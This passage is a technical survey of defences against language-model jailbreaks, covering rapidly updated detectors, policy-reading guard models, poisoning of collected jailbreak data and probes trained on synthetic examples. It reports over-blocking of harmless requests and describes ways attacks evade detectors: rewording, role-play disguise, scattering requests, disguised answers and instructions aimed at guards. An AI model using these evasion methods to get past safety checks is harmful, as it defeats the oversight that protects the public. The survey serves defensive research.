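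In the experiment, the developer learns of all six strategies at once and trains one detector on them. Real jailbreaks appear one after another, which brings back the risk that an update weakens resistance to older attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested repeated updates with a dataset built from ten jailbreak methods. Its detector blocked every attack in the test after a median of two updates, half as many as Llama Guard needed under the same conditions. After adapting, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85% on the kind of data it was first trained on, compared with 80% for Llama Guard. Both detectors still made a fair number of errors on the older data.

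RapidResponseBench also assumes that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, by analysing stored answers with tools that are too slow to run while a user waits. In the experiment, the judge model's verdict is treated as correct. A real developer has to find a handful of successful attacks among millions of conversations, and an attack that the analysis misses will never reach the training set. To spot new attacks earlier, AdaptiveGuard flags inputs that look unlike its training data, and it caught 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks this way. On live traffic, though, many unfamiliar inputs would be harmless.

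Finally, the benchmark does not measure response time. Anthropic has since published figures for some of the steps involved.

### Use in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic adopted the method within months. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards Anthropic introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At launch, the detectors covered only biological weapons. Anthropic lists jailbreak proliferation among its methods for reinforcing these detectors and cites Peng and colleagues, several of whom were on its staff. It aims to respond to a jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on severity, and notes that the method works less well on attacks unlike the observed ones.

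Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also describes an experiment on attacks written by people. Anthropic had previously invited outsiders to break its detectors. It split about 16,000 prompts from that exercise in half by date, trained a detector on variants of the attacks in the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

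This is a more realistic test than RapidResponseBench, because the attacks in the later half come from people who kept trying and could change their approach. However, both halves are from the same exercise, so many of the later attacks probably come from the same participants and reuse their earlier ideas. The experiment therefore shows how well a detector generalizes to later attacks by the same people. It doesn't show how they would have reacted to the new detector, because Anthropic built it after the exercise had ended.

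Anthropic also reports that creating a new detector takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but putting it into the product can add days. The total response time therefore depends mainly on how long it takes to find the attack and release the detector. Anthropic's response plan allows 1 to 10 days for most adjustments to its detectors, and weeks or months for attacks that exploit a fundamental weakness, because these may need a new kind of defence.

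To find attacks, Anthropic pays outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats these detectors. It also runs larger detectors on stored conversations and pays other companies to watch public forums and black markets. RapidResponseBench assumes that the developer learns of successful attacks, and these measures are meant to make that assumption true. Anthropic does not say how many attacks the measures miss, and nobody could know that number directly.

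Anthropic predicted at launch that, with these measures, highly effective public jailbreaks of this kind would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. To stay at 10%, such jailbreaks could appear at most once every 50 days if each took five days to fix, or once every 100 days if each took ten.

After the update, the detector also wrongly flagged 21.5% of the questions in a set of graduate-level biology problems, up from 17.9%. Testing on WildChat would probably have missed this increase. Anthropic attributes it to more blocking of biology in general, and suggests adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data.

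### Systems that collect attacks automatically

RapidResponseBench gives the developer the first few attacks. Later systems try to automate the search for such attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that searches the web for new jailbreaks and can update itself without human help.

GuardrailAgent stores about 2,400 jailbreak prompts from popular public datasets, summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks, and about 900 answers that models gave after a successful attack. When a prompt arrives, the system compares it with the most similar stored prompts. If none is close enough, a language model checks whether the prompt fits one of the strategies in the paper summaries. A final check compares the target model's answer with the stored answers. An update only adds entries to these collections, so the system doesn't need training or generated variants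 of observed attacks.

Checking only the prompts, GuardrailAgent detected 93.1% of more than 1,400 jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak safety training. Detection rose to 93.9% when GuardrailAgent also checked the model's answers. Llama Guard 4, the best existing detector in the comparison, caught 72.0%. When Chang and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model that runs the checks, GuardrailAgent's overall detection fell to 87.8%.

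The high detection rate applies mostly to attack methods that were already in the stores. The stored prompts included some generated with two of the tested methods, and the summaries covered the papers that introduced several others. A second experiment better shows how the system adapts. Chang and colleagues emptied the stores and let the system add only those attacks that the check on the prompt missed but the check on the answer caught. Detection from the prompt alone rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks.

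Most of this gain came from attacks that reuse a fixed template, where one stored example resembles all the rest. The system learned much more slowly from PAIR and a related method, TAP. In both, a model keeps rewriting the prompt, so each attack looks different from the last. Even with full stores, the system caught only 70% to 91% of these attacks, depending on the method and the target model.

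Learning from mistakes also requires detecting them, so it depends on the earlier assumption that successful attacks can be found afterwards. Chang and colleagues tested jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B. The check on the prompt missed 13.7% of them, and the check on the answer caught only 15.9% of those misses. At these rates, the system would learn from roughly one in six of the attacks that the prompt check missed.

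On 1,000 benign prompts, GuardrailAgent raised false alarms on 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. In the earlier example with a million benign requests a day, that would be 16,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Some of the false alarms came from the automatic collection. One of the public datasets contained harmless role-play prompts among the jailbreaks, including a request for a coding tutor and one for a travel plan. GuardrailAgent therefore flagged a mentor who wanted a debugging exercise for interns and a guide who wanted a one-day itinerary for Rome. A person reviewing the dataset could have removed these prompts, but the update would have taken longer.

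GuardrailAgent is quick to update, but its checks are slow and fairly expensive. Checking the prompt took 6.8 seconds on average and checking the answer took another 3.6 seconds, mostly spent waiting for an outside language model. A benign request normally goes through both checks, which costs about $0.009, or $9,000 for a million requests.

Chang and colleagues also tried rewording attacks until they no longer resembled the stored prompts. Of the reworded attacks, 16.1% got past the comparison with stored prompts, 3.3% got past the full prompt check, and 1.4% obtained a harmful answer, compared with 4.9% of the attacks in their original wording. Rewording apparently damaged many of the attacks. The results are encouraging, but the test only covered attackers who tried to evade the comparison with stored prompts. An attacker who could test prompts against the complete system might do better.

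Other systems automate different parts of the process. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard model against an attacking model that keeps developing new jailbreaks. Proliferation doesn't include this search for new attacks. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs on nine benchmarks, although recall doesn't measure how many harmless requests it would block. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard already running in a product, where a new round of updates starts whenever the system confirms a failure on live traffic.

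### Protecting the training pipeline

The travel plan entered GuardrailAgent's store by accident, but attackers can also add misleading material to a training set on purpose. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that someone who controls a small share of the jailbreaks a developer collects can make the automatically updated detector block harmless requests or miss harmful ones. They tested two defences and, before publishing, informed the developers they thought might be affected.

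In the first defence, a language model checks each collected jailbreak for signs of tampering before proliferation. In the tests, it wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of the corrupted ones. It missed 24.1% when the tampering was of the type hardest to recognize. Screening is difficult because the clean jailbreaks are also malicious prompts.

Huang and colleagues also had the screening model remove the corrupted part and keep the rest, which worked badly. Of the cases it correctly identified, 35% had nothing left afterwards and 56% still contained traces of the tampering. Discarding a suspicious example seems safer. The developer loses a real attack in 3.8% of cases, but this does little harm if other examples of the same jailbreak are available. If a suspicious prompt is the only known example, a person should probably look at it before discarding it.

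The second defence replaces the model that writes the variants with one trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. Huang and colleagues used Meta SecAlign, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and repeated an attack that had made the detector flag 98% of harmless questions about professional law. With SecAlign, the detector flagged 0% of them. They tested this defence only against an attack that causes false alarms, and did not report whether it prevents the detector from missing jailbreaks.

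Neither defence has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it. Huang and colleagues used fixed, hand-written attacks, and they point out that other researchers have broken both SecAlign and several detectors with stronger methods. They expect automated attacks to get past any model that writes variants. A model that can only paraphrase might be harder to manipulate, but they think it would also write worse variants. The choice of model is already limited because the GPT and Claude models they considered refuse to write jailbreak variants.

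A person who reads the collected attacks before training could catch some of the tampering that the automatic screen misses. This would take little time with only a handful of observed attacks. It becomes harder for systems that gather thousands of prompts from the web or live traffic, where the developer automated the process to avoid this manual work.

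## Experiments with guard models that read a written policy

A developer who has no examples of a new attack, or no time to train on them, can describe the attack in a written policy that a guard model reads along with each conversation. A new rule takes effect as soon as the developer adds it. An ordinary classifier instead learns from examples that people have labelled according to the policy, so changing the rules means labelling and training again. A developer can also use a description of the attack to generate training examples for a classifier, but that takes longer.

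### A worked example

Suppose pupils discover that the homework assistant, which refuses to solve problems outright, will correct any wrong answer they give it. They type in nonsense and get the solution back. The developer writes this rule:

> Flag a conversation if the user gives a wrong answer to a homework problem and asks for the correct one. Do not flag it if the user shows any working. Always flag it if the user says the problem is part of a test.

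In a clear case, a pupil writes that the answer to question 4 is "banana" and asks the assistant to correct it. The answer is wrong, and the pupil wants the right one but has shown no working, so the guard model flags the conversation.

In a borderline case, a pupil who has to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20 writes "3*x* = 15, so *x* = 12" and asks for the correct answer. The guard lets the conversation through because subtracting 5 from both sides counts as working. If the developer changes only the policy's wording, from "any working" to "working for every step", the same guard blocks the same conversation, because the pupil never showed how to get from 3*x* to *x*.

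The rule would be ambiguous for a pupil who shows working on a test problem if its last sentence did not begin with "always". OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written for the company's own policy-reading guard, advises developers to state which rule takes priority when two conflict. It also recommends including four to six short examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden content, and avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually". In early testing, the guard worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or roughly 300 to 450 words.

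Writing a good policy can take much longer than installing it. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which accompanied a set of ready-made policies, says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, which anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it is a public version of Safety Reasoner, a tool the company uses in its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. Given a policy and some content, gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or changing harms and for developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier, and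 both conditions usually apply to a newly discovered jailbreak.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results from three tests. In the internal test, the guard received several policies at once and was counted as correct only if its verdict was right under every policy. The other two tests used public collections of labelled content.

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
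|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The extra training helped most when testing several policies at once, where it raised the larger model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%. Model size had a much smaller effect. The 46.3% score is hard to judge because the report does not give the number of policies in each test. The false positive rate also can't be calculated from the F1 scores alone.

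OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. No developer has that many examples of a new attack on the day it appears, so a policy-reading guard could serve as the stopgap in the earlier 30-day comparison while the developer collects data to train a classifier.

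OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner in a similar way when it launches a model. The company often starts with strict policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total compute.

### Policies with many rules

A developer who adds a rule for every new attack will end up with a long policy. The *User guide* reports a small but meaningful loss of accuracy with each policy added to the prompt. Two research groups have built tests for guards that must apply many rules at once.

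In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a family of guard models on 40,000 different policies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand these to 5,000, combined the rules into policies, and paired the policies with simulated conversations that followed or broke them. The rules cover much more than safety, including when a company's chatbot may offer a refund. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and uses none of the training rules. Llama Guard 3, which accepts custom rules but was trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 score of only 13.1% on DynaBench.

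Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, argue that many DynaBench rules, such as a ban on emojis, test whether a model can follow instructions rather than whether it can enforce a safety policy. Their benchmark pairs 1,000 conversations on subjects such as fraud, privacy and academic integrity with policies at three levels of difficulty:

- **Single rules.** The guard can check each rule separately. Some of the rules concern the right subject but do not apply to the conversation.
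- **Dependent rules.** The policy adds exceptions, like the one for pupils who show working, and conditions that make a rule stricter, like the one for tests.
- **New frameworks.** The policy has a similar structure but uses invented concepts that it defines itself. For the homework assistant, it might define a "hollow offering" as a wrong answer without working and forbid the assistant to "complete" one.

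The guard has to list every rule that the conversation breaks. Zhang and colleagues tested five guard models and ten general-purpose models (from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and six Chinese companies). Of the guards, only the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard could list broken rules from a full policy. For the others, the researchers asked about one rule at a time and combined the answers. The scores below are the share of cases in which the list was exactly right.

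| Model | How it read the policy | Single rules | Dependent rules | New frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Lowest of the ten general models | Whole | 39.2% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Rule by rule | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
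| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Rule by rule | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | Rule by rule | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | Rule by rule | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | Rule by rule | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These scores look worse than they would for an ordinary detector, which only has to decide whether to flag a conversation. The policies contain about 16 rules at the easiest level, 29 at the middle and 33 at the hardest, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5 would need to judge about 96% of rules correctly to get 54.0% of the lists right. It would need about the same accuracy per rule to get 35.3% right with 29 rules, so much of its drop between these levels could come from having more rules. With new frameworks, the accuracy per rule falls to about 94%.

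By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b falls from 94% to 87% when rules start to depend on each other, so the dependencies seem to make the task harder for it. Most of the loss disappears when it judges one rule at a time. But this requires up to 39 checks per conversation instead of one, and in the experiment the researchers had already picked out the parts of the policy relevant to each rule.

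Zhang and colleagues also found that when models failed on single rules, they had often matched a keyword without checking who made the statement or whether that person had denied it. When models failed on dependent rules, they had often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, and missed other details that ruled it out. All ten general-purpose models also refused to judge some conversations, from 0.2% for Grok 4.3 to 7.9% for GPT-5.5. The scores exclude these refusals, but a live product would need a way to handle them.

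### Sensitivity to order and wording

In most policies, the order of the rules carries no meaning. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether order affected guards' verdicts by giving them the same rules in the original order, in reverse and at random. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell 7.4 points, from 81.7% with the original order to an average of 74.2% across the other orderings. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, lost 2.8 points when it answered directly and none when it reasoned in writing first.

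Li and colleagues then removed from each policy only the rules that a conversation had broken, which made the conversation acceptable. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of these cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B and 82% for Qwen3-4B when it wrote out its reasoning. DynaGuard-8B apparently flagged many conversations because they resembled violations, regardless of the policy. Li and colleagues conclude that its training weakened its ability to reason about policies. But they compared it with a smaller model, so other differences between the two could also explain the result.

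This weakness affects developers more when they correct a policy than when they add to it. If a rule written in a hurry blocks harmless requests, the guard may keep blocking them even after the developer deletes the rule.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a policy in ways that three human annotators agreed had not changed its meaning, then had four small commercial models judge records of agents' actions under each version. They also ran the identical prompt several times, because a model can give different verdicts on the same input. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts differed in 6.8% of comparisons where the policy had not changed.

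Of the policy rewrites, moving the exceptions from the individual rules into a section at the start had the most consistent effect. For three models, it reversed between 6.4% and 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the test with the original policy did. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no extra reversals under any of the rewrites, although its verdicts still changed between repeated runs 6.3% of the time.

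When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of these changes went in the expected direction. In each model, the replacement reversed at least three times as many verdicts as any cosmetic change to the policy. This suggests that the models react more strongly to real changes than to cosmetic ones, although Weng and colleagues describe the two reactions as comparable in strength. The guards do apply the policy's content, but some of their verdicts also depend on how it is phrased.

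The margin can be far larger in older small models. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms on 97% of the harmless items in XSTest, a test set for excessive caution. Paraphrasing the policy cut this to 49%, and swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut it to 33%. The paraphrase raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate only from 21% to 24%. Because an edit can change the results even when it keeps the policy's meaning, a developer would need to measure recall and false positives again after each one. This adds an evaluation step to a method whose main attraction is that it needs no training.

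### The price of written reasoning

Writing out its reasoning made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to the order of the rules, but the model has to do this for every request. Li and colleagues timed several guards on the same type of processor, one conversation at a time, and averaged the times over two benchmarks.

| Guard | Reasoning | Time per conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.24 seconds | 69.3% |
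| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Written | 8.38 seconds | 71.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | None | 1.30 seconds | 76.7% |
| LPG-4B | Internal | 0.75 seconds | 84.5% |

Qwen3-4B took 35 times as long when it wrote out its reasoning as when it answered directly. Reasoning raised its accuracy by less than two points but its F1 score from 49% to 65%. At these speeds, a service with a million requests a day would need about 97 processors for the reasoning version and about three for the direct one. Handling several conversations at once would reduce both numbers. With reasoning, a user would still wait eight seconds for each answer, unless the guard checked the conversation afterwards, when it could no longer block it.

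The gain from reasoning also depends on the guard model. Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard to answer either directly or after written reasoning, and found that F1 differed by only 1.3 points between the two modes.

Li and colleagues designed LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail) to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay. They trained a teacher model to write out what the user wants and which rules apply, then trained LPG to replace this text with ten internal steps in which it feeds its own activations back into itself. LPG writes only the verdict and the rule numbers of any violations. Most of its lead in the table comes from one benchmark, GuardSet-X, and LPG had been trained on that benchmark's training portion. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%.

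LPG also doesn't provide a written explanation, which a developer might want when a verdict looks wrong. However, OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, such as language that does not reflect the policy it received.

A policy-reading guard saves a developer nearly all the setup time, but it adds computing and delay to every request, and its verdicts vary with the phrasing. A trained classifier requires most of the work before release, and each check afterwards takes little computing or time. How long the guard stays in use therefore matters a great deal. Eight seconds per request may be acceptable for the three days after an attack appears, but probably not for a year.

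OpenAI reduces the compute needed by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only the content they select to Safety Reasoner. This works well for a known subject such as biology. But a new jailbreak that disguises its subject might get past the small classifiers, and then Safety Reasoner would never check it, however good the policy was.

### Training on altered policies

If guards learn to flag whatever looks bad in general, one remedy is to train them on pairs of cases that differ only in policy. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *AdaGuard* for guards that check what an agent has done. They took records of agents' actions and changed a permission, a threshold or an exception in the policy, so that the same actions became acceptable or unacceptable. They also made pairs in which the policy stayed the same and the agent's behaviour changed. In a third set of examples,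 they reordered or renumbered the rules to teach the guard that these changes should not affect the verdict.

On 1,000 test cases built in the same way, AdaGuard-8B was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B and 76.1% for GPT-5.2. AdaGuard-8B caught 82.2% of violations, and its precision implies a false positive rate of about 3%, which would mean some 32,000 false alarms on a million benign requests. GPT-5.2 caught more violations, 93.8%, but flagged roughly 42% of the acceptable cases.

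On DynaBench the order was reversed, with DynaGuard-8B scoring 80.1% and AdaGuard-8B 76.8%, so each guard beat the other on the test from its own makers. AdaGuard may have improved because the altered policies taught it to read policies more closely, or mainly because it saw the same kind of agent records in training as in the test. Feng and colleagues say they have not run the controlled comparisons needed to tell which part of the training produced the improvement. Their reinforcement learning stage seems to have contributed little, since the 8B model had already reached 88.4% before it, though under a slightly different evaluation procedure.

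### Disguised attacks

A guard can apply a policy perfectly and still miss a jailbreak that the policy doesn't cover. Suppose a pupil asks the homework assistant for a scene in which a boy says that the answer to question 4 is "banana" and his teacher corrects him. The rule in the worked example covers wrong answers given by the user, but here a fictional character gives the wrong answer. A guard that follows the text exactly will let the request through. The developer can add fictional characters to the rule, but the next pupil may encode the request or spread it over five messages.

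The benchmarks in this section mostly measure whether a guard can match a visible act to the right rule. SafePyramid gives a guard credit for recognizing that the chatbot was quoting a statement rather than making it, but a role-play jailbreak succeeds when a guard dismisses harmful content as a character's words. DynaBench includes users who try to persuade a chatbot to break its rules, though its policies mainly cover business conduct.

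Li and colleagues come somewhat closer to testing disguise. LPG-4B had an F1 score of 96.4% on HarmBench, a general safety test, and 84.1% on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts. The two collections differ in other respects, so disguise may not explain the whole gap. In both cases, the policies listed forbidden subjects and did not describe a new technique for the guard to find, which a rapid response would require.

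The guard also has to read the attacker's text, which can contain instructions meant for the guard. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard say something that its system instructions prohibited. The 20b version resisted in 51.2% of cases, down from 63.9% for the model it came from, and the 120b version in 72.8%, down from 78.0%. These tests used the guards as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so the figures may not apply when they classify content. AdaGuard's input format keeps the policy in a trusted section and marks the conversation as untrusted evidence. To find out whether a guard withstands a particular jailbreak, a developer still needs examples, because the guard has to be tested on disguised versions of that jailbreak.

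## Experiments with detectors trained on examples generated from a description

A developer can use a description once, to have a language model write labelled examples for training a smaller detector, instead of giving the description to a guard model with every conversation. The main risk is that the generated examples may look quite unlike what attackers send. This risk is lower with jailbreak proliferation because it starts from a real attack.

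### From a description to a detector

The developer starts with a definition of the behaviour and a contrasting example, which is a pair of similar conversations, only one of which shows the behaviour. For the homework assistant, the definition might be "the assistant gives a finished answer to a homework problem inside a story". One conversation might then contain a play in which a teacher reads out the solution to a pupil's equation, while in the other the teacher explains only the first step before the bell rings.

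A language model then writes new conversations of both sorts. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, requested them in batches until there were 300 of each, asking for variety and listing openings the model had already used. Each request specifies which sort to write, so nobody has to label the results by hand.

Direct requests like these can leave shortcuts in the data. When McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for messages about high-stakes and low-stakes situations for *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, particular words in the messages gave away the stakes. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o invent the situations first and then write messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed messages that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous and those that a simple word-counting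 classifier could sort by terms such as "minor" or "trivial". Some shortcuts remained, and a phrase like "minor wound" could still mislead the finished detector about a dangerous situation.

The developer next runs the conversations through the model that the detector will protect and records its activations at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives every token a score:

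*z*ₜ = *θ* · *a*ₜ

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, and *θ* is the list of weights. The probe then has to combine the token scores into one score for the conversation. A common method, softmax pooling, takes an average in which high-scoring tokens count more:

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₛ*z*ₛ, where *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*φ*) / [exp(*z*₁/*φ*) + … + exp(*z*ₛ/*φ*)]

The conversation has *s* tokens, and *φ* controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose a conversation has four tokens, three scoring 0 and one scoring 10. A plain average gives 2.5, the maximum gives 10, and softmax pooling gives 7.1 if *φ* is 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used. The high-scoring token has more influence than in a plain average, but the other tokens still lower the result. The probe then converts the pooled score to a number between 0 and 1 using 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). Training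 adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

Finally, the developer runs the detector on benign traffic and sets the threshold so that only a small share is flagged. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set their detectors' thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the filtered collection of ChatGPT requests that Peng and colleagues also used.

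McKenzie and colleagues generated their dataset in about three hours, running up to 100 GPT-4o requests at once, and then took up to two hours to train probes on a single processor. These times exclude designing the prompts, extracting the activations and testing the result. The whole process takes far longer than editing a guard model's policy, but a developer could finish it within a day of writing the description.

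### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses this method with much larger detectors. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it had a language model generate synthetic examples from a constitution, a written set of rules about which content a model may and may not provide. Anthropic then trained two detectors on these examples, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. According to Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, the system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

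These detectors learn the rules only from their training examples, so changing a rule means generating new examples, retraining the detector, choosing a new threshold and testing again. Updating Fable 5's biology rules this way took weeks.

To test the detectors, Anthropic asks outside testers for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to most or all of a set of dangerous questions. A language model grades each answer against a list of topics a full answer would cover. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the grader is also instructed to look for concrete steps and to consider whether an incomplete answer still makes significant progress. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as complete as an unprotected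 model's.

Their tests of the 2025 design found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a detector that had not seen the question. Such disguises also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces the model's capability less.

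An exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, replaced the two detectors. It took about 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, a two-stage version screens all traffic with a small classifier and passes about 10% of it to a larger one.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
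|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 67 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 19 |

The exchange classifier had half the vulnerability rate of the older design, but the counts are small. At the older rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The two-stage version had a similar rate over more queries, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real, though its testers worked with different questions and rewards.

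The first stage of that version accounts for about 77% of its compute because it processes everything. In the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses the protected model's existing activations. A probe combined with a separate classifier then checks whatever the first probe flags. They averaged the probe's scores over consecutive tokens during training to keep one odd token from causing a flag.

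The final system used 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 27 times less than the older two-detector design. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a trial in which its outputs did not affect users. On a million requests a day, this would mean 500 refusals instead of 3,800. Some of the refused requests would be real attacks, so 0.05% is not exactly a false positive rate. Biologists would probably see a higher rate.

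Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. No one in Anthropic's reward programme had found such a jailbreak for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

These results show that a detector trained on synthetic examples can perform well in a real product. They are less informative about rapid response, because the constitution describes forbidden subjects, which rarely change, rather than a new attack technique. Anthropic also had far more time and testing effort than a developer has in the first days after an attack.

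### How many examples a probe needs

Checkervarty, an independent researcher, measured how a probe's performance on three concepts depends on the number of generated examples. "High-stakes" means the situation in a conversation could lead to serious harm, "harmful" means the assistant's reply could hurt someone, and "instruction" means the reply does what the user asked.

The 14 evaluation sets for the probes contain 6,462 conversations, drawn from sources such as medical records, chatbot logs and tool-using agents. Most of the "harmful" sets pair one question with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe cannot succeed just by recognizing the topic. The six "instruction" sets each cover a different failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document, or answering the previous question again.

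Four language models generated the training data: Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of their examples, usually with eight random selections at each size. Most experiments used activations from Google's Gemma-3-27B, and Checkervarty repeated the main experiments on three smaller models.

The generators used two kinds of prompt. The general prompt contained only a definition and an example, which might be all a developer has when a behaviour is new. The detailed prompt added a paragraph describing the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets, which a developer could write only with some knowledge of the traffic. The table shows the AUROC for Gemma-3-27B, averaged over the four generators.

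| Concept | Prompt | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | General | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| High-stakes | Detailed | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | General | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Harmful | Detailed | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction | General | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Instruction | Detailed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

With the general prompt, "harmful" probes trained on 30 examples scored within 0.03 of those trained on 590, and "high-stakes" probes came within 0.06 after 80 examples. "Instruction" probes reached only 0.71 with 590 examples. Probes trained on real conversations from the evaluation sources reached about 0.98 on all three concepts, so the low "instruction" score comes from the synthetic data, not from a limit on what a probe can detect.

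Some generators differed from the average. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote the "harmful" examples, the probe was still 0.09 below its final level with 30 examples. The "instruction" probes trained on Llama's examples got worse with more data from the general prompt, falling from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. Generating more examples therefore may not fix a weak result.

The detailed prompt, which described the traffic, helped much more. With 590 examples, it raised the average "instruction" score from 0.71 to 0.84 but made no difference to the "harmful" score. With 10 examples, it made the "harmful" probes worse, perhaps because it spread so few examples over four kinds of conversation.

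To compare the concepts on one scale, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each set of results:

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^(−*k*))

*A*(*n*) is the AUROC after *n* examples, *L* is the starting level, *U* is the level the curve approaches, and *k* is its steepness. The half-gain size, *m*, is the number of examples that produces half of the total improvement. Its median was 22 for both "high-stakes" and "harmful", and 164 for "instruction".

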